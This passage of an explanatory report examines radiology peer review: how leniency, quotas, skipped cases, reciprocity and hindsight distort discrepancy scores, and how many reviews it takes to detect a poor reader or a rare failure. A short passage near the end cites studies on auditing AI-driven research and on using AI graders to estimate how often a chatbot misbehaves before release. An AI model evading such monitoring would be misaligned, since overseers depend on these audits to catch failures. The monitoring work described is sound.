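These results are good, but the test suited the method because, according to the supplement, the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model that they then used to analyse it. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* draws its settings from 33,989 real studies, yet the supplement describes those settings as "effectively arbitrary choices" that are only roughly based on data. Äijö and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can miss features of real practice. Their main affiliation is Covera Health, a New York company that works on radiology quality, so they have a commercial reason to want such a method to succeed.

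Under the model, the reader and the reviewers make their mistakes independently once the patient's true condition is fixed, but radiologists often make the same mistakes. If a tumour is so faint that most people miss it, the reader and all three reviewers may agree that the scan is normal, and the auditor will treat their agreement as strong evidence that they are right. In RADPEER the reviewer works with the original report open, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The method would be safer if reviewers graded the images before they saw the report.

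The model also uses one set of error rates for all the reviewers, although Äijö and colleagues note in their supplement that an auditor could estimate each reviewer's rates separately. In Bern, one reviewer flagged a third as many reports as the others, so a single set would have fit none of them well. Äijö and colleagues advise repeating the triple reviews if the panel changes, and making new estimates of the probabilities for each condition.

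A less obvious problem arises when a practice compares individual readers. The auditor estimates the probability of an error in flagged and passed reports from all the readers together, then applies those probabilities to each reader, which pulls everyone's estimated error rate towards the average. In the earlier example, 3.5% of the group's reports are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct reports. Across the group, a flagged report therefore has a 52% chance of being wrong, and a passed report has a 1.5% chance. A reader who is wrong 10% of the time would have 7.8% of reports flagged, and applying the group's probabilities would give an estimated error rate of only 5.4%. A reader who is wrong 1% of the time would get an estimate of 2.8%.

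The worse reader still ranks below the better one, but most of the gap between them disappears. This narrowing couldn't show up in the simulation because all 100 of its radiologists were equally good. It probably also explains how the Bayesian method produced less variable results than those from reviewers who are never wrong. Äijö and colleagues suggest using the method to find radiologists whose work is out of line. The simple correction formula would be less biased for that purpose, provided the practice had good estimates of sensitivity and false flags.

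It isn't clear how well the method would work when errors are rare. The simulated radiologists were wrong in one in six cases, and half of their patients had the condition. If only 3.5% of reports were wrong, 300 triple-reviewed examinations would contain about 10 errors, too few to estimate reviewer sensitivity with any precision. A practice would need many more triple reviews, or a set of reports with planted errors.

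## How incentives and workload distort the scores

Corrections for reviewers' mistakes assume that reviewer sensitivity and the false flag rate are the same for every report. But a reviewer may go easy on a friend or a senior colleague, hurry through reviews at the end of a long day, or judge an old miss harshly because a newer scan makes it obvious. Workload can also determine which reports get reviewed.

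Some of the distortion is deliberate, such as clicking "agree" without opening the images, but much of it is probably ordinary bias in reviewers trying to be fair. Most of the distortions lower the recorded disagreement rate, while hindsight bias and retaliation would raise it. Researchers have measured a few of these effects, but the evidence for the others is mostly what radiologists believe about themselves and their colleagues.

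### Reluctance to record a colleague's error

A radiologist who notices a colleague's mistake may give it a milder score than it deserves, or not record it. In 2018 the RADPEER committee sent participants a 26-question survey, and more than 300 practices responded. Chaudhry and colleagues published the results in 2020. According to Radiology Business, 31% of respondents said their practices under-recorded significant discrepancies, and 44% said theirs did not. Just over half (52%) were afraid of having colleagues score their work, 20% worried about being humiliated in public, and 35% found it awkward to judge radiologists senior to them. Also, 56% thought the data could come out in malpractice lawsuits, and 38% thought it could harm a physician's credentials.

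These are opinions about how colleagues behave, and the 31% doesn't measure how often significant discrepancies go unrecorded. It would include respondents whose practices fail to record one in ten as well as those whose practices fail to record nine in ten. About a third of respondents to an earlier ACR survey also admitted to under-reporting at their practices, so the belief is at least stable.

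In a smaller survey, Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Canada asked its 39 staff radiologists about their own conduct before it introduced a review system without anonymity in 2012. Health Imaging's *Radiologists want honesty, anonymity from peer reviews* reports that 81% of the 36 who replied said they routinely told colleagues about errors. Most of the other seven or so had less than 10 years' experience, and more experienced radiologists were more comfortable pointing out errors to their juniors. Two thirds of respondents thought that reviews without anonymity could damage relationships in the department, and 42% thought they could affect job security and rankings.

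If reviewers are more lenient with senior colleagues, the scores can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a senior radiologist gets 4% of reports wrong and a junior one gets 3% wrong. Reviewers record 30% of the senior's errors and 60% of the junior's, and never flag a correct report. The senior's recorded error rate is 1.2% and the junior's is 1.8%. Neither survey measured whether senior radiologists receive more lenient scores.

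Radiologists at one centre documented only 114 discrepant opinions among 1.9 million reports, or about one in 17,000. Most of those reports probably never had a second reading, so this figure isn't comparable with rates from reports that were reviewed. But if colleagues had looked back at 2% of them and disagreed as often as RADPEER reviewers do (2.9%), they would have found about 1,100 discrepancies. Either colleagues looked back at very few reports, or many of those who disagreed didn't record it.

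Fear of the consequences can be reasonable. In PSQH's *Peer Review* (2012), Teri Yates describes a real case with the names changed. A radiologist reported a brain CT taken after a car accident as negative, although it showed bleeding. The patient also had a blood clot, and doctors had started a drug that prevents clotting and can make bleeding worse. The radiology group's own random review caught the error 48 hours later, in time for doctors to stop the drug, and the patient was not harmed.

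The hospital then asked that the radiologist stop working there. It advised the group to give up the radiologist's privileges voluntarily, because the radiologist would have to disclose a formal refusal in every later application. Yet the group had reviewed more than 1,400 of the radiologist's reports in 2011 and found clinically significant errors in 0.9%, near the bottom of the 0.8% to 9.2% range Yates gives for community practice. Yates worked for Radisphere, a radiology group that promoted an alternative to RADPEER, and one case can't show how often hospitals react like this. But anyone in the group who heard about it had a good reason to avoid looking for errors.

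### Quotas and quick cases

A review quota usually counts every case equally, even though some take much longer than others. *On Cherry-Picking the Easy Radiology Reads, Part 1*, a 2011 opinion column in Diagnostic Imaging, describes the same problem in ordinary reading, where a normal CT that takes three minutes earns the same fee as a complicated one that takes half an hour and carries far more legal risk. At the speeds measured in Bern, a reviewer who had to do 20 reviews could finish in about 7 minutes by choosing mammograms, but would need 30 minutes for abdominal CTs. Maurer and colleagues found that agreeing is also quicker than disagreeing.

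Choosing quick cases can lower the recorded rate of 3s and 4s even if every score is honest. In RADPEER's pilot, reviewers gave a 3 or 4 to only 0.1% of mammograms, compared with 0.8% of all the reports they reviewed. Suppose half of a practice's reports are for quick scans with a rate of 0.1%, and half are for slow scans with a rate of 1.5%. A random sample would give a rate of 0.8%, but if reviewers took 80% of their cases from the quick scans, they would record about 0.4%.

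How often reviewers do this is unknown, because RADPEER lets them choose their own cases and its database doesn't list the reports they passed over. But respondents to the 2018 survey named non-random selection as one reason for under-reporting, along with unwillingness to spend time documenting discrepancies. Among practices that did not use RADPEER routinely, 53% gave the time it takes as the reason, and 18% said it did not significantly improve quality.

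Practices have tried money and flexible schedules to get reviews done. Pyatt told Diagnostic Imaging in 2014 that some practices cut a radiologist's bonus by 10% for missing the minimum number of reviews. Hershey paid a few hundred dollars twice a year to those who met their quota, but a few people still fell short each time. Pyatt was also fine with a radiologist doing 20 reviews every Friday, as long as the selection was random.

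A bonus for completed reviews pays the same for a score of 1 as for a 3, so it doesn't directly reward leniency. It does reward speed, and the fastest way to meet a quota is to agree without looking. If reviewers did that for a fifth of their cases, a disagreement rate of 3.0% would be recorded as 2.4%. According to Radiology Business, Larson also told the RSNA audience that incentives produce half-hearted participation, and that under compulsory review radiologists "game the system, and protect their friends". This was one experienced leader's view, and Larson didn't say how many reviewers behave this way.

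Reviewers who see little point in peer review also have less reason to do it carefully. In a survey by Cindy Lee and colleagues, about 45% of radiologists were dissatisfied with their review programme, and nearly all of those complained of too little learning, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. Only 547 of more than 17,000 invitations produced usable responses, so unhappy radiologists may be over-represented.

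### Assigned cases that reviewers left unscored

Even when software assigns the cases, reviewers can avoid an awkward case by not completing the review. Jennifer Broder told the RSNA that radiologists in scored programmes sometimes skip cases with significant errors because they don't want to submit a poor score. This would be more harmful than skipping at random, because it removes the cases a practice most needs to see.

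In the pilot described in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, the ten reviewers finished between 26% and 100% of their assigned cases, and four finished less than two thirds. Two reviewers accounted for more than half of all unscored cases. Completion also varied by type of scan, from 65% for ultrasound to 90% for nuclear medicine.

The low figures don't prove that reviewers were avoiding difficult cases or protecting colleagues, because nobody recorded why cases went unscored and some of the reasons were technical. The software selected old cases whose images or reports were no longer accessible, and early on it also selected procedures that reviewers couldn't assess, such as joint injections. It sometimes paired an examination of the upper digestive tract with one of the lower. Reviewers who put a case off for long enough had to sign in to the review program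 and search for the images by hand.

Selective skipping could still have made a large difference to the discrepancy rate. If reviewers had skipped problem cases so often that 5% of the 536 unscored reports were discrepant, the rate for all 2,241 assigned cases would have been 1.7% instead of the 0.7% that reviewers recorded.

The later Alberta programme allows a rough check. Its reviewers completed 93% of their assignments, so they must have scored most of the kinds of cases that pilot reviewers left unscored. If those cases had contained that many discrepancies, the recorded rate should have risen to about 1.5%, but it stayed at 0.69%. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale avoidance in Alberta, although a reviewer who has to score an awkward case can still give it a 1.

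Completion was also low outside Alberta. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, the Alberta paper, cites another programme in which reviewers completed an average of 53% of their cases over a year. In RADPEER's pilot, fewer than 10% of the participating radiologists completed more than 200 reviews.

### Reciprocity at Johns Hopkins

Radiologists who receive a bad score might respond by giving more bad scores. Researchers at Johns Hopkins looked for this in reviews by 13 neuroradiologists from January 2016 to the end of 2017. The division's software randomly selected colleagues' reports from the previous 24 hours and showed the reviewer the report and images, but not the author's name. The reviewer either agreed or recorded a missed or misinterpreted finding, described it, and marked it as clinically significant or not. The original reader then received an email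 about the discrepancy that didn't identify the reviewer.

Each month, radiologists had to do at least 3 reviews for every 100 cases they read, so someone who read 600 cases had to do at least 18. Meeting this quota counted towards their annual bonus.

The researchers divided the two years into half-months and counted the discrepancies each radiologist received and submitted in each. In their statistical model, a radiologist who received none submitted an average of 0.47 per half-month. Each discrepancy received multiplied that number by about 1.14 (e^0.13), which amounts to one extra discrepancy submitted for every 15 received. The table gives the main results, with the model's coefficients converted into percentages.

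| Period and type of discrepancy received | Change in number submitted, per discrepancy received | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same half-month, any type | +14% | +8% to +21% |
| Next half-month, any type | −9% | −17% to +2% |
| Same half-month, not clinically significant | +14% | +5% to +25% |
| Same half-month, clinically significant | +30% | −4% to +73% |

The paper gives the total number of discrepancies as both 468 and 486. The second figure is almost certainly right, because radiologists submitted 161 discrepancies in half-months when they also received one and 325 in other half-months, which adds up to 486.

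The researchers suspect retaliation, reasoning that a radiologist may be grateful to hear about a serious miss but annoyed by a trivial complaint. They found a statistically significant link only for discrepancies that were not clinically significant. But the estimate for clinically significant discrepancies was about twice as large, and it fell short of statistical significance because it was so imprecise. The study therefore doesn't show that radiologists react more strongly to trivial complaints.

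The order of events within each half-month is also unknown. A radiologist who submitted a discrepancy on the 3rd and received one on the 12th is counted the same as a radiologist who received one first and then submitted one. If radiologists took several days to react, some reactions to emails that arrived on the 14th or 15th should have appeared in the next half-month, but the estimate for that period was slightly negative.

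Workload could produce the same pattern even if radiologists did not react to the discrepancies they received. A radiologist who reads twice as many scans gives colleagues twice as many reports to review and owes twice as many reviews under the 3% rule, so the numbers of discrepancies received and submitted would tend to rise and fall together. The software recorded how many reviews each person did, but the researchers describe no adjustment for this in their model. Comparing the days just before each email with the days just after it would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers had only half-monthly totals.

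They also consider a more favourable explanation, that a radiologist who has just learned of a mistake checks colleagues' reports more carefully. In that case, the extra discrepancies could be real errors that the reviewer would otherwise have missed. Retaliating against a particular person would have been difficult because neither side knew who the other was, although a determined reviewer could have found out who wrote a report from the hospital's records.

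Even if the whole effect were retaliation, it would be small. The radiologists submitted an average of 0.75 discrepancies each per half-month, and if they received about as many, the effect would have raised the total by about a tenth. Differences between reviewers were much larger. One radiologist submitted an average of 3.26 per half-month, about a third of the division's total, and may have been stricter or may have done more reviews. Excluding that radiologist lowered the main result only from 14% to 13%.

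### Hindsight from the later scan

A RADPEER reviewer usually judges the old report with the patient's new scan open, as the ACR describes, and so knows where to look on the earlier images. This biases the review because, as *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains, people who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time. The bias doesn't require bad intent, and the reviewer may not notice it.

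A later scan helps reviewers find real errors because it is evidence of whether the report was wrong. But it makes significant discrepancies harder to identify, because it is harder to judge with hindsight whether the original reader should have avoided the error. Reviewers in the mammography study that Brady describes saw signs of cancer in 34 more of every 100 earlier mammograms with hindsight than when reading blind. Giving the original reader a 3 for those mammograms would be unfair, even if the cancer was there.

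Hindsight tends to make reviewers find more discrepancies and score them more harshly. RADPEER's recorded rates are low despite this bias, so it is more likely that leniency, inattention and case selection keep a substantial number of errors from being recorded, since their combined effect has to outweigh the effect of hindsight.

The age of the old report also matters, because a disease can develop further in two years than in two weeks. Pyatt told Diagnostic Imaging that the RADPEER committee was still debating how old a case could be, and that he was leaning towards limiting cases to the last couple of months. The committee's main concern was whether doctors could still act on a miss, but a shorter gap should also reduce hindsight bias. The Johns Hopkins software went further and selected reports from the previous 24 hours. Its reviewers had no later scan to bias them, but they often had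 to judge the report without knowing the final diagnosis.

A practice could have reviewers score the old report before they open the new scan, then let them revise the score after seeing it. The first score would judge the original radiologist more fairly, and the revised score would be a better guide to whether the report was wrong. This would take more time than RADPEER's usual procedure.

### What might reduce the distortions

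Many radiologists want anonymity, but they disagree about whether it would help. At Sunnybrook, 92% thought peer review should be anonymous. In the RADPEER survey, 38% thought anonymity would improve the reporting of disagreements and 30% thought it would not. Anonymity can mean hiding the author's name, which makes it harder to favour a friend or spare a senior colleague, or hiding the reviewer's name, which protects the reviewer from resentment.

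The best measured evidence comes from Loyola, where significant discrepancies rose fivefold after radiologists began using a tool that prompted random reviews and hid the author's name. Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019), in *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, also followed 14 radiologists in three sections that didn't adopt the tool, who recorded no significant discrepancies in either period. This makes a hospital-wide change a less likely explanation for the rise, although a group that never records a significant discrepancy is a weak comparison. Individual rates also varied so much that a few reviewers may account for most of the increase.

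Software assignment may not have been enough by itself to cause the rise at Loyola, because software also chose the cases in Alberta and the recorded rate there was still low. The two settings differ in many ways, including the types of scan, but hiding the author's name may have raised the rate at Loyola more than the random prompts did. A practice could test this by hiding the name for a randomly chosen half of its reviews.

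A more certain benefit of software assignment is that the practice can count the cases reviewers leave unscored. A manager can see that one reviewer completed 26% of assignments and ask someone else to review the rest. Monthly reports to each reviewer may also help. In one programme that the Alberta team cite, completion rose from 42% to 76% over a year after reviewers began to receive them. The team considered such reports more acceptable than financial penalties or software that blocks a radiologist's other work until the reviews are done, but none of these measures ensures that reviewers look carefully.

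The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest barring radiologists from submitting reviews for seven days after they receive a discrepancy, so that any immediate anger can pass. They didn't test this pause, and if workload explains their result, it would only delay reviews.

Another option is to keep the results out of decisions about pay and discipline. The Johns Hopkins researchers would show them only to the individual radiologist, not to the department's leaders. Lahey's experience is encouraging. Its radiologists recorded 64 discrepancies in the last 10 months of RADPEER and 488 in the first 10 months of peer learning, when submissions no longer counted towards performance evaluations. But Lahey also dropped scores, made submissions anonymous and changed how radiologists found cases, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from removing the threat to careers.

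Hospitals would still need a way to judge each radiologist's competence. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes a process intended to provide data on individual competence while preserving a culture of improvement and teamwork. A practice could also use its random sample only to estimate the department's overall error rate, and review a radiologist separately when there is a specific concern. Reviewers would then have less reason to protect one another, but the practice would lose the comparison between individual radiologists, one of the main arguments for scoring.

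## How many reviews it takes to find a poor reader or a rare failure

A practice that stops comparing individual radiologists may lose less than it seems, because few practices review enough reports to compare them reliably. The number of reviews a practice needs depends on whether it wants to estimate its overall discrepancy rate, spot a reader who is much worse than the rest, or catch a serious but very rare failure. A random sample large enough to estimate the overall rate can be nearly useless for the other two purposes.

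| Aim | Example | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an overall rate | A rate of 3%, to within 0.75 percentage points | About 2,000 for the whole practice |
| Spot a poor reader | A recorded rate of 0.8% where the average is 0.4% | About 2,000 for each reader |
| Catch a rare failure | A failure in 1 of 100,000 reports | About 300,000 |

### Estimating an overall rate

The usual calculation treats each review as a separate draw with the same chance, *p*, of producing a discrepancy. This is the binomial model. In *n* reviews the expected number of discrepancies is *n* × *p*, and the 95% margin of error around the recorded rate is roughly

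1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a rate of 3%, the 95% margin of error is 2.4 percentage points either way with 200 reviews, 0.75 with 2,000 and 0.24 with 20,000. The total number of reports hardly affects this margin unless the practice reviews a large share of them. A quota set as a percentage of volume therefore gives large practices much more precise estimates than small ones. A 2% quota produces 200 reviews a year in a practice that writes 10,000 reports and 20,000 in a network that writes a million.

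The formula fails when reviewers find nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported operations without complications of a simple rule for this case. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. They credit the rule to Hanley, and it is now called the rule of three.

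The rule follows from the binomial model. If events occur at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact version for planning an audit. An auditor needs 29 reviews without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10%, and 2,995 to show that it is no higher than 0.1%.

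The abdominal imaging department that recorded no significant discrepancies in nearly 1,700 random reviews could therefore put an upper limit of about 0.18% on its rate of recorded significant discrepancies. If reviewers catch only 60% of significant errors, the limit on the actual rate of such errors is about 0.3%, and if they catch only 10%, it is about 1.8%.

### Spotting a poor reader

To compare readers, a practice needs a large enough sample from each. In the simulation by Äijö and colleagues, even reviewers who were never wrong could misjudge a radiologist's error rate by 7 or 8 percentage points, because they checked only 90 of each radiologist's examinations.

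Poor readers are harder to find when discrepancies are rare. Suppose a practice reviews 300 reports from each radiologist, and the average radiologist has a significant discrepancy in 0.4% of reports, which is RADPEER's rate. That radiologist would have 1.2 discrepancies on average and a 30% chance of having none. A radiologist with twice that rate would have a 9% chance of having none. If the practice investigated anyone with four or more, it would wrongly flag about 3% of average radiologists and catch only 22% of those with twice the average rate. A radiologist would need about four and a half times the average rate to have an 80% chance of being caught.

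To choose a better sample size, the practice can decide how often it is willing to flag an average reader by mistake and how often it wants to catch a poor one. The second figure is the power of the test. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the approximate number of reviews for each reader is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the average recorded rate and *p*₁ is the poor reader's. Telling 0.8% from 0.4% takes about 2,000 reviews, or slightly more in an exact calculation, because discrepancies come in whole numbers. Telling 7% from 3.5% takes only about 220, so the 200 to 300 cases per radiologist in the American external reviews were about enough to find a reader twice as bad as average.

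Few practices would quickly collect 2,000 reviews of one radiologist. At Lahey, colleagues scored each radiologist on two random cases a day under RADPEER, according to Radiology Today. At that rate, 2,000 reviews would take about four and a half years, assuming 220 working days a year. They would take between two and three years at three to four reviews a day, which Diagnostic Imaging gives as the average. The locum in Drogheda and Navan had left after one year, too soon for 2,000 reviews at either rate.

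Better reviewing can save more time than a larger sample. The next table compares a hypothetical average reader, who gets 3.5% of reports significantly wrong, with a poor one, who gets 7% wrong. Only the quality of the reviewing changes.

| Share of errors reviewers catch | False flag rate | Recorded rate, average reader | Recorded rate, poor reader | Reviews needed per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
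| 11% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2,000 |
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 370 |
| 60% | 2% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 670 |
| 100% | 0% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 220 |

Raising sensitivity from 11% to 60% cuts the number of reviews needed by about four fifths. The reduction is smaller if the more careful reviewers also flag 2% of correct reports, because false flags add the same noise to everyone's results. Even then, each careful review could take three times as long as a quick one without increasing the total review time. A practice with a low recorded rate should probably try to find out what its reviewers are missing before asking them to review more.

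### Sample sizes in mammography and surgery

Breast screening is a useful comparison because auditors can check a radiologist's reading of a mammogram against whether the woman was later diagnosed with cancer, instead of relying on a colleague's opinion. Even with something this close to an answer key, they still need large samples.

Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many screening mammograms a radiologist must read before an audit can confirm adequate performance. They set the minimum at the 10th percentile of American radiologists, which is 2.4 cancers found per 1,000 screens. A radiologist who finds the median number, 4.4 per 1,000, needs 2,770 screens before the 95% confidence interval is entirely above that minimum. American radiologists read an average of 1,777 a year and are required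 to read 480, while England requires 5,000.

The figure of 2,770 screens assumes a radiologist whose measured rate is exactly the median. With that many screens, a radiologist whose true rate is the median would measure below it by chance about half the time and fail to clear the minimum. By the formula above, adjusted for the stricter interval used to get 2,770, an 80% chance of clearing the minimum would take around 6,000 screens.

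Burnside and colleagues also followed four radiologists at their own institution for three years. Each read about 1,900 screens a year. Seven of the 12 annual results were too uncertain to show whether the radiologist was above the minimum. Two of the four fell below it in one of the years, which might have led to an unnecessary investigation. When the researchers combined all three years, all four passed, but a combined figure may not reflect how well someone reads now.

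Recalls for further tests are much more common than cancers, so the same researchers needed only 120 screens to confirm that a radiologist with the median recall rate was within the limit. But the recall rate is a weaker measure of skill, because a radiologist could have an ordinary rate while recalling the wrong women.

Measuring one radiologist's sensitivity is harder still, because only women with cancer count towards it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) estimates that a radiologist who reads the minimum number of mammograms required in the United States may see two to four women with cancer in a year. If there were three, a radiologist who catches 80% of cancers would have a 51% chance of catching all three, and one who catches 60% would have a 22% chance.

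The same difficulty arises with death rates among surgeons' patients. England began publishing these rates for individual surgeons in 2013, and Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely they were to reveal a dangerous surgeon. For colon cancer operations, 3.0% of patients died within 90 days, and the median surgeon had 55 cases over three years. With that many cases, the chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients die at three times the national rate is about 20%, and raising it to 90% would take more than 200 cases. For hip replacement, the death rate was 0.4%, the same as RADPEER's rate of significant discrepancies, and an 80% chance of detecting a surgeon with five times the average rate would take more than 500 cases. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where fewer than one patient in 1,000 died, most surgeons would retire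 before doing enough operations for a high death rate to be reliably detected.

All but one surgeon across the six procedures had an acceptable published result. Harrison and colleagues point out that this isn't reliable evidence that those surgeons were performing acceptably. They recommend judging individual surgeons on more common outcomes, analysing rare outcomes mainly by hospital, and keeping a running comparison of actual and expected results instead of waiting for a report every few years. Running comparisons can catch a decline earlier, but they also lead to more reviews of surgeons who are doing nothing wrong.

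### Comparing many readers at once

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for one reader but adds up across a department. If 40 equally good radiologists each had a 5% chance of being flagged, there would be two false alarms on average and an 87% chance of at least one.

Now suppose 36 of the 40 are average and 4 are twice as bad. With 300 reviews each and the four-discrepancy rule, the department would expect to flag about one of the poor readers and one of the average ones. With 2,000 reviews each, it would flag about three poor readers and two average ones. Even with the larger sample, a flag would only be a reason to look more closely.

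The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of readers. For 40 readers, that raises the number of reviews needed from 2,000 per reader to about 4,400. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, warn that the correction may be too conservative when hundreds of people are compared, because it can miss real outliers. They suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which allows some false alarms but limits their share of the people flagged.

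*Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that reports about 85% of the scans in England's lung cancer screening programme tracks how often each radiologist refers patients for further discussion. At the minimum of 125 reports a quarter, the measured rate for a radiologist whose true referral rate is 5% will often be about 2 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The company therefore treats a radiologist as an outlier only after two consecutive quarters above the threshold. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% in each quarter, the chance of one in both quarters is 0.25%.

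The rule also makes real outliers harder to catch. An outlier with a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold in one quarter has only a 25% chance of exceeding it two quarters in a row. The 0.25% holds only if the quarters are independent. A radiologist who reports scans from an area with older or sicker patients will tend to have a high rate every quarter. Babar and colleagues found that radiologists could exceed the threshold for such reasons while reporting correctly.

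When the company identifies an outlier, a specialist re-reads their last 25 cases of the kind that caused the concern. If the specialist agrees with 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. A sample of 25 can reveal a serious problem, but it's too small to show that someone's performance has returned to normal.

Auditors can allow for differences in the cases readers see by calculating an expected number of discrepancies for each reader. Suppose a practice records discrepancies in 1% of CT reports and 0.2% of plain X-ray reports. In 300 reviews, a reader with 250 CTs and 50 X-rays would be expected to have 2.6 discrepancies, while a reader with the opposite mix would be expected to have 1.0. Three discrepancies would be unremarkable for the first reader but three times the expected number for the second. It is harder to adjust for the difficulty of individual cases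 than for the type of scan.

Factors that the adjustment leaves out make readers' results differ more than they would by chance alone. Pavlou and colleagues measured this in deaths after heart surgery at 41 hospitals in England and Wales. After they adjusted for each patient's risk, the results still varied so much that they had to multiply the variance by 4.39. This made the limits for normal performance about twice as wide. Without that correction, several more hospitals would have counted as outliers.

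Which hospitals were flagged also depended on the method. Pavlou and colleagues tried three methods, which together flagged three of the 41 hospitals. Only one hospital, which had unusually few deaths, was flagged by all three. Just one method flagged the only hospital with unusually many deaths. The median hospital had performed more than 2,300 operations, far more than the number of reviews most practices have for any one radiologist.

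Two of the three methods were hierarchical models, which assume that true rates vary between hospitals or readers and use data from the whole group to estimate how much. In the version that Pavlou and colleagues applied to individual patients, each estimate is a weighted average of the hospital's or reader's own rate and the group's, with more weight on the group's rate when that hospital or reader has few cases. Suppose readers' true error rates average 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and reviewers record errors in 7% of one reader's reports. The model would estimate that reader's rate at about 4.9% after 100 reviews, 5.8% after 300 and 6.5% after 1,000.

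This protects readers with few reviews from being judged on bad luck. The effect fades as reviews accumulate, unlike the narrowing produced by the Bayesian method described earlier. But a poor reader with few reviews will look close to average, so the practice should report how uncertain each estimate is. A few extreme readers can also make the model treat wide differences as normal, which helps to hide those readers.

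### Catching a rare failure

A random sample is least useful for failures that are both serious and very rare. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 reports, a random sample of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of containing one. The other 95% of the time, the auditor finds nothing and can conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below 0.06%. A system that writes a million reports a year could stay below that rate and still produce almost 600 failures a year.

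An auditor needs about 300,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours at a minute each, for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If reviewers notice only 60% of such failures, the auditor needs about 500,000 for the same chance of noticing one. An auditor who can't do that many reviews has to choose reports that are more likely to be wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to audits of whether people still understand research done by AI. It assumes that auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent. The second assumption matters if auditors review work in batches. If failures tend to cluster within batches, 5,000 outputs read in 50 batches of 100 may be little more informative than 50 outputs drawn independently. The paper recommends that auditors choose much of what they examine but select a portion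 at random to track trends.

Software can read far more than people can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used AI models to grade about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. They set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. Before releasing a model, they had it answer messages from past conversations and used its failure rates to predict how often it would fail in real use. For one kind of misbehaviour they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and real use, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

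False flags also become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. A set of 300,000 outputs with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would contain about 3 failures. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs would raise about 300 false flags, so someone would have to check about 100 false flags for every real failure.

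## Choosing reports for review by risk or by software

A practice that can't review hundreds of thousands of reports can start with those where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. It can use records of past errors to choose them, or run software that compares every report with its images. Both methods should find more errors per hour of review than random sampling. But the reviewed reports don't represent the rest, so the practice needs an extra step to estimate its overall error rate.

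### Using past errors to choose the next case

Yun Sheu, a radiology resident in Pittsburgh, and colleagues published an early model for choosing which reports to review in 2010. They used 612,890 preliminary reports written by residents and senior radiologists at a large hospital between 1999 and 2004. They compared each one with the scan's final report to find discrepancies, graded these by severity, and had the major ones reviewed again. Sheu reports more than 64,000 significant discrepancies in Radiology Business Journal's *The Top Five Medical Imaging IT Projects of 2010*.

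The team gave each type of error one score for harm to the patient and another for financial cost. For each of 246 readers, they then calculated a priority for 12 categories of examination (X-ray, CT and MRI, each for four parts of the body):

priority = harm × money × probability of error / review time.

Colleagues should next review that reader's highest-priority category. Suppose a reader gets 1% of head CTs wrong, such errors score 8 for harm and 5 for money, and a review takes two minutes. The priority is 8 × 5 × 0.01 / 2, or 0.20. The same reader gets 3% of limb X-rays wrong, with scores of 3 and 2 and a review time of half a minute, which gives 0.36. Under the model, the X-rays come first, although a head CT error is much worse, because a reviewer can check four X-rays in the time one CT takes.

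Multiplying harm by money is an odd choice, since both are consequences of the same error and adding them would be more natural. An error that scores 10 for harm and 1 for money gets a product of 10, while one that scores 5 for both gets 25. A potentially fatal error could therefore rank low because it costs little money.

Sheu and colleagues showed that they could calculate these priorities, but they did not test whether reviews chosen this way found more errors than random ones. They also had an unusually large amount of data, with 64,000 discrepancies, or about 22 for each reader in each category. A practice that records significant discrepancies in 0.4% of its reviews would need about 5,000 reviews of one radiologist to collect 20, an average of fewer than two for each of the 12 categories.

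*Redefining the Practice of Peer Review Through Intelligent Automation Part 2* (Reiner, 2017) proposed giving every examination a risk score, reviewing the high-risk ones and assigning them to reviewers blind. Reiner argued that the usual random 5% sample may seriously underestimate a practice's error rate. A small random sample is imprecise, but it is as likely to include too many errors as too few. The underestimates described earlier come mainly from errors that reviewers overlook or don't record, which a risk score doesn't prevent.

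### Comparing the report with the images

Software can also sort reports by risk before a person reviews any of them. One program analyses the images for a particular abnormality, and another checks whether the report mentions it. If the first program finds the abnormality but the report doesn't mention it, a radiologist looks at the case.

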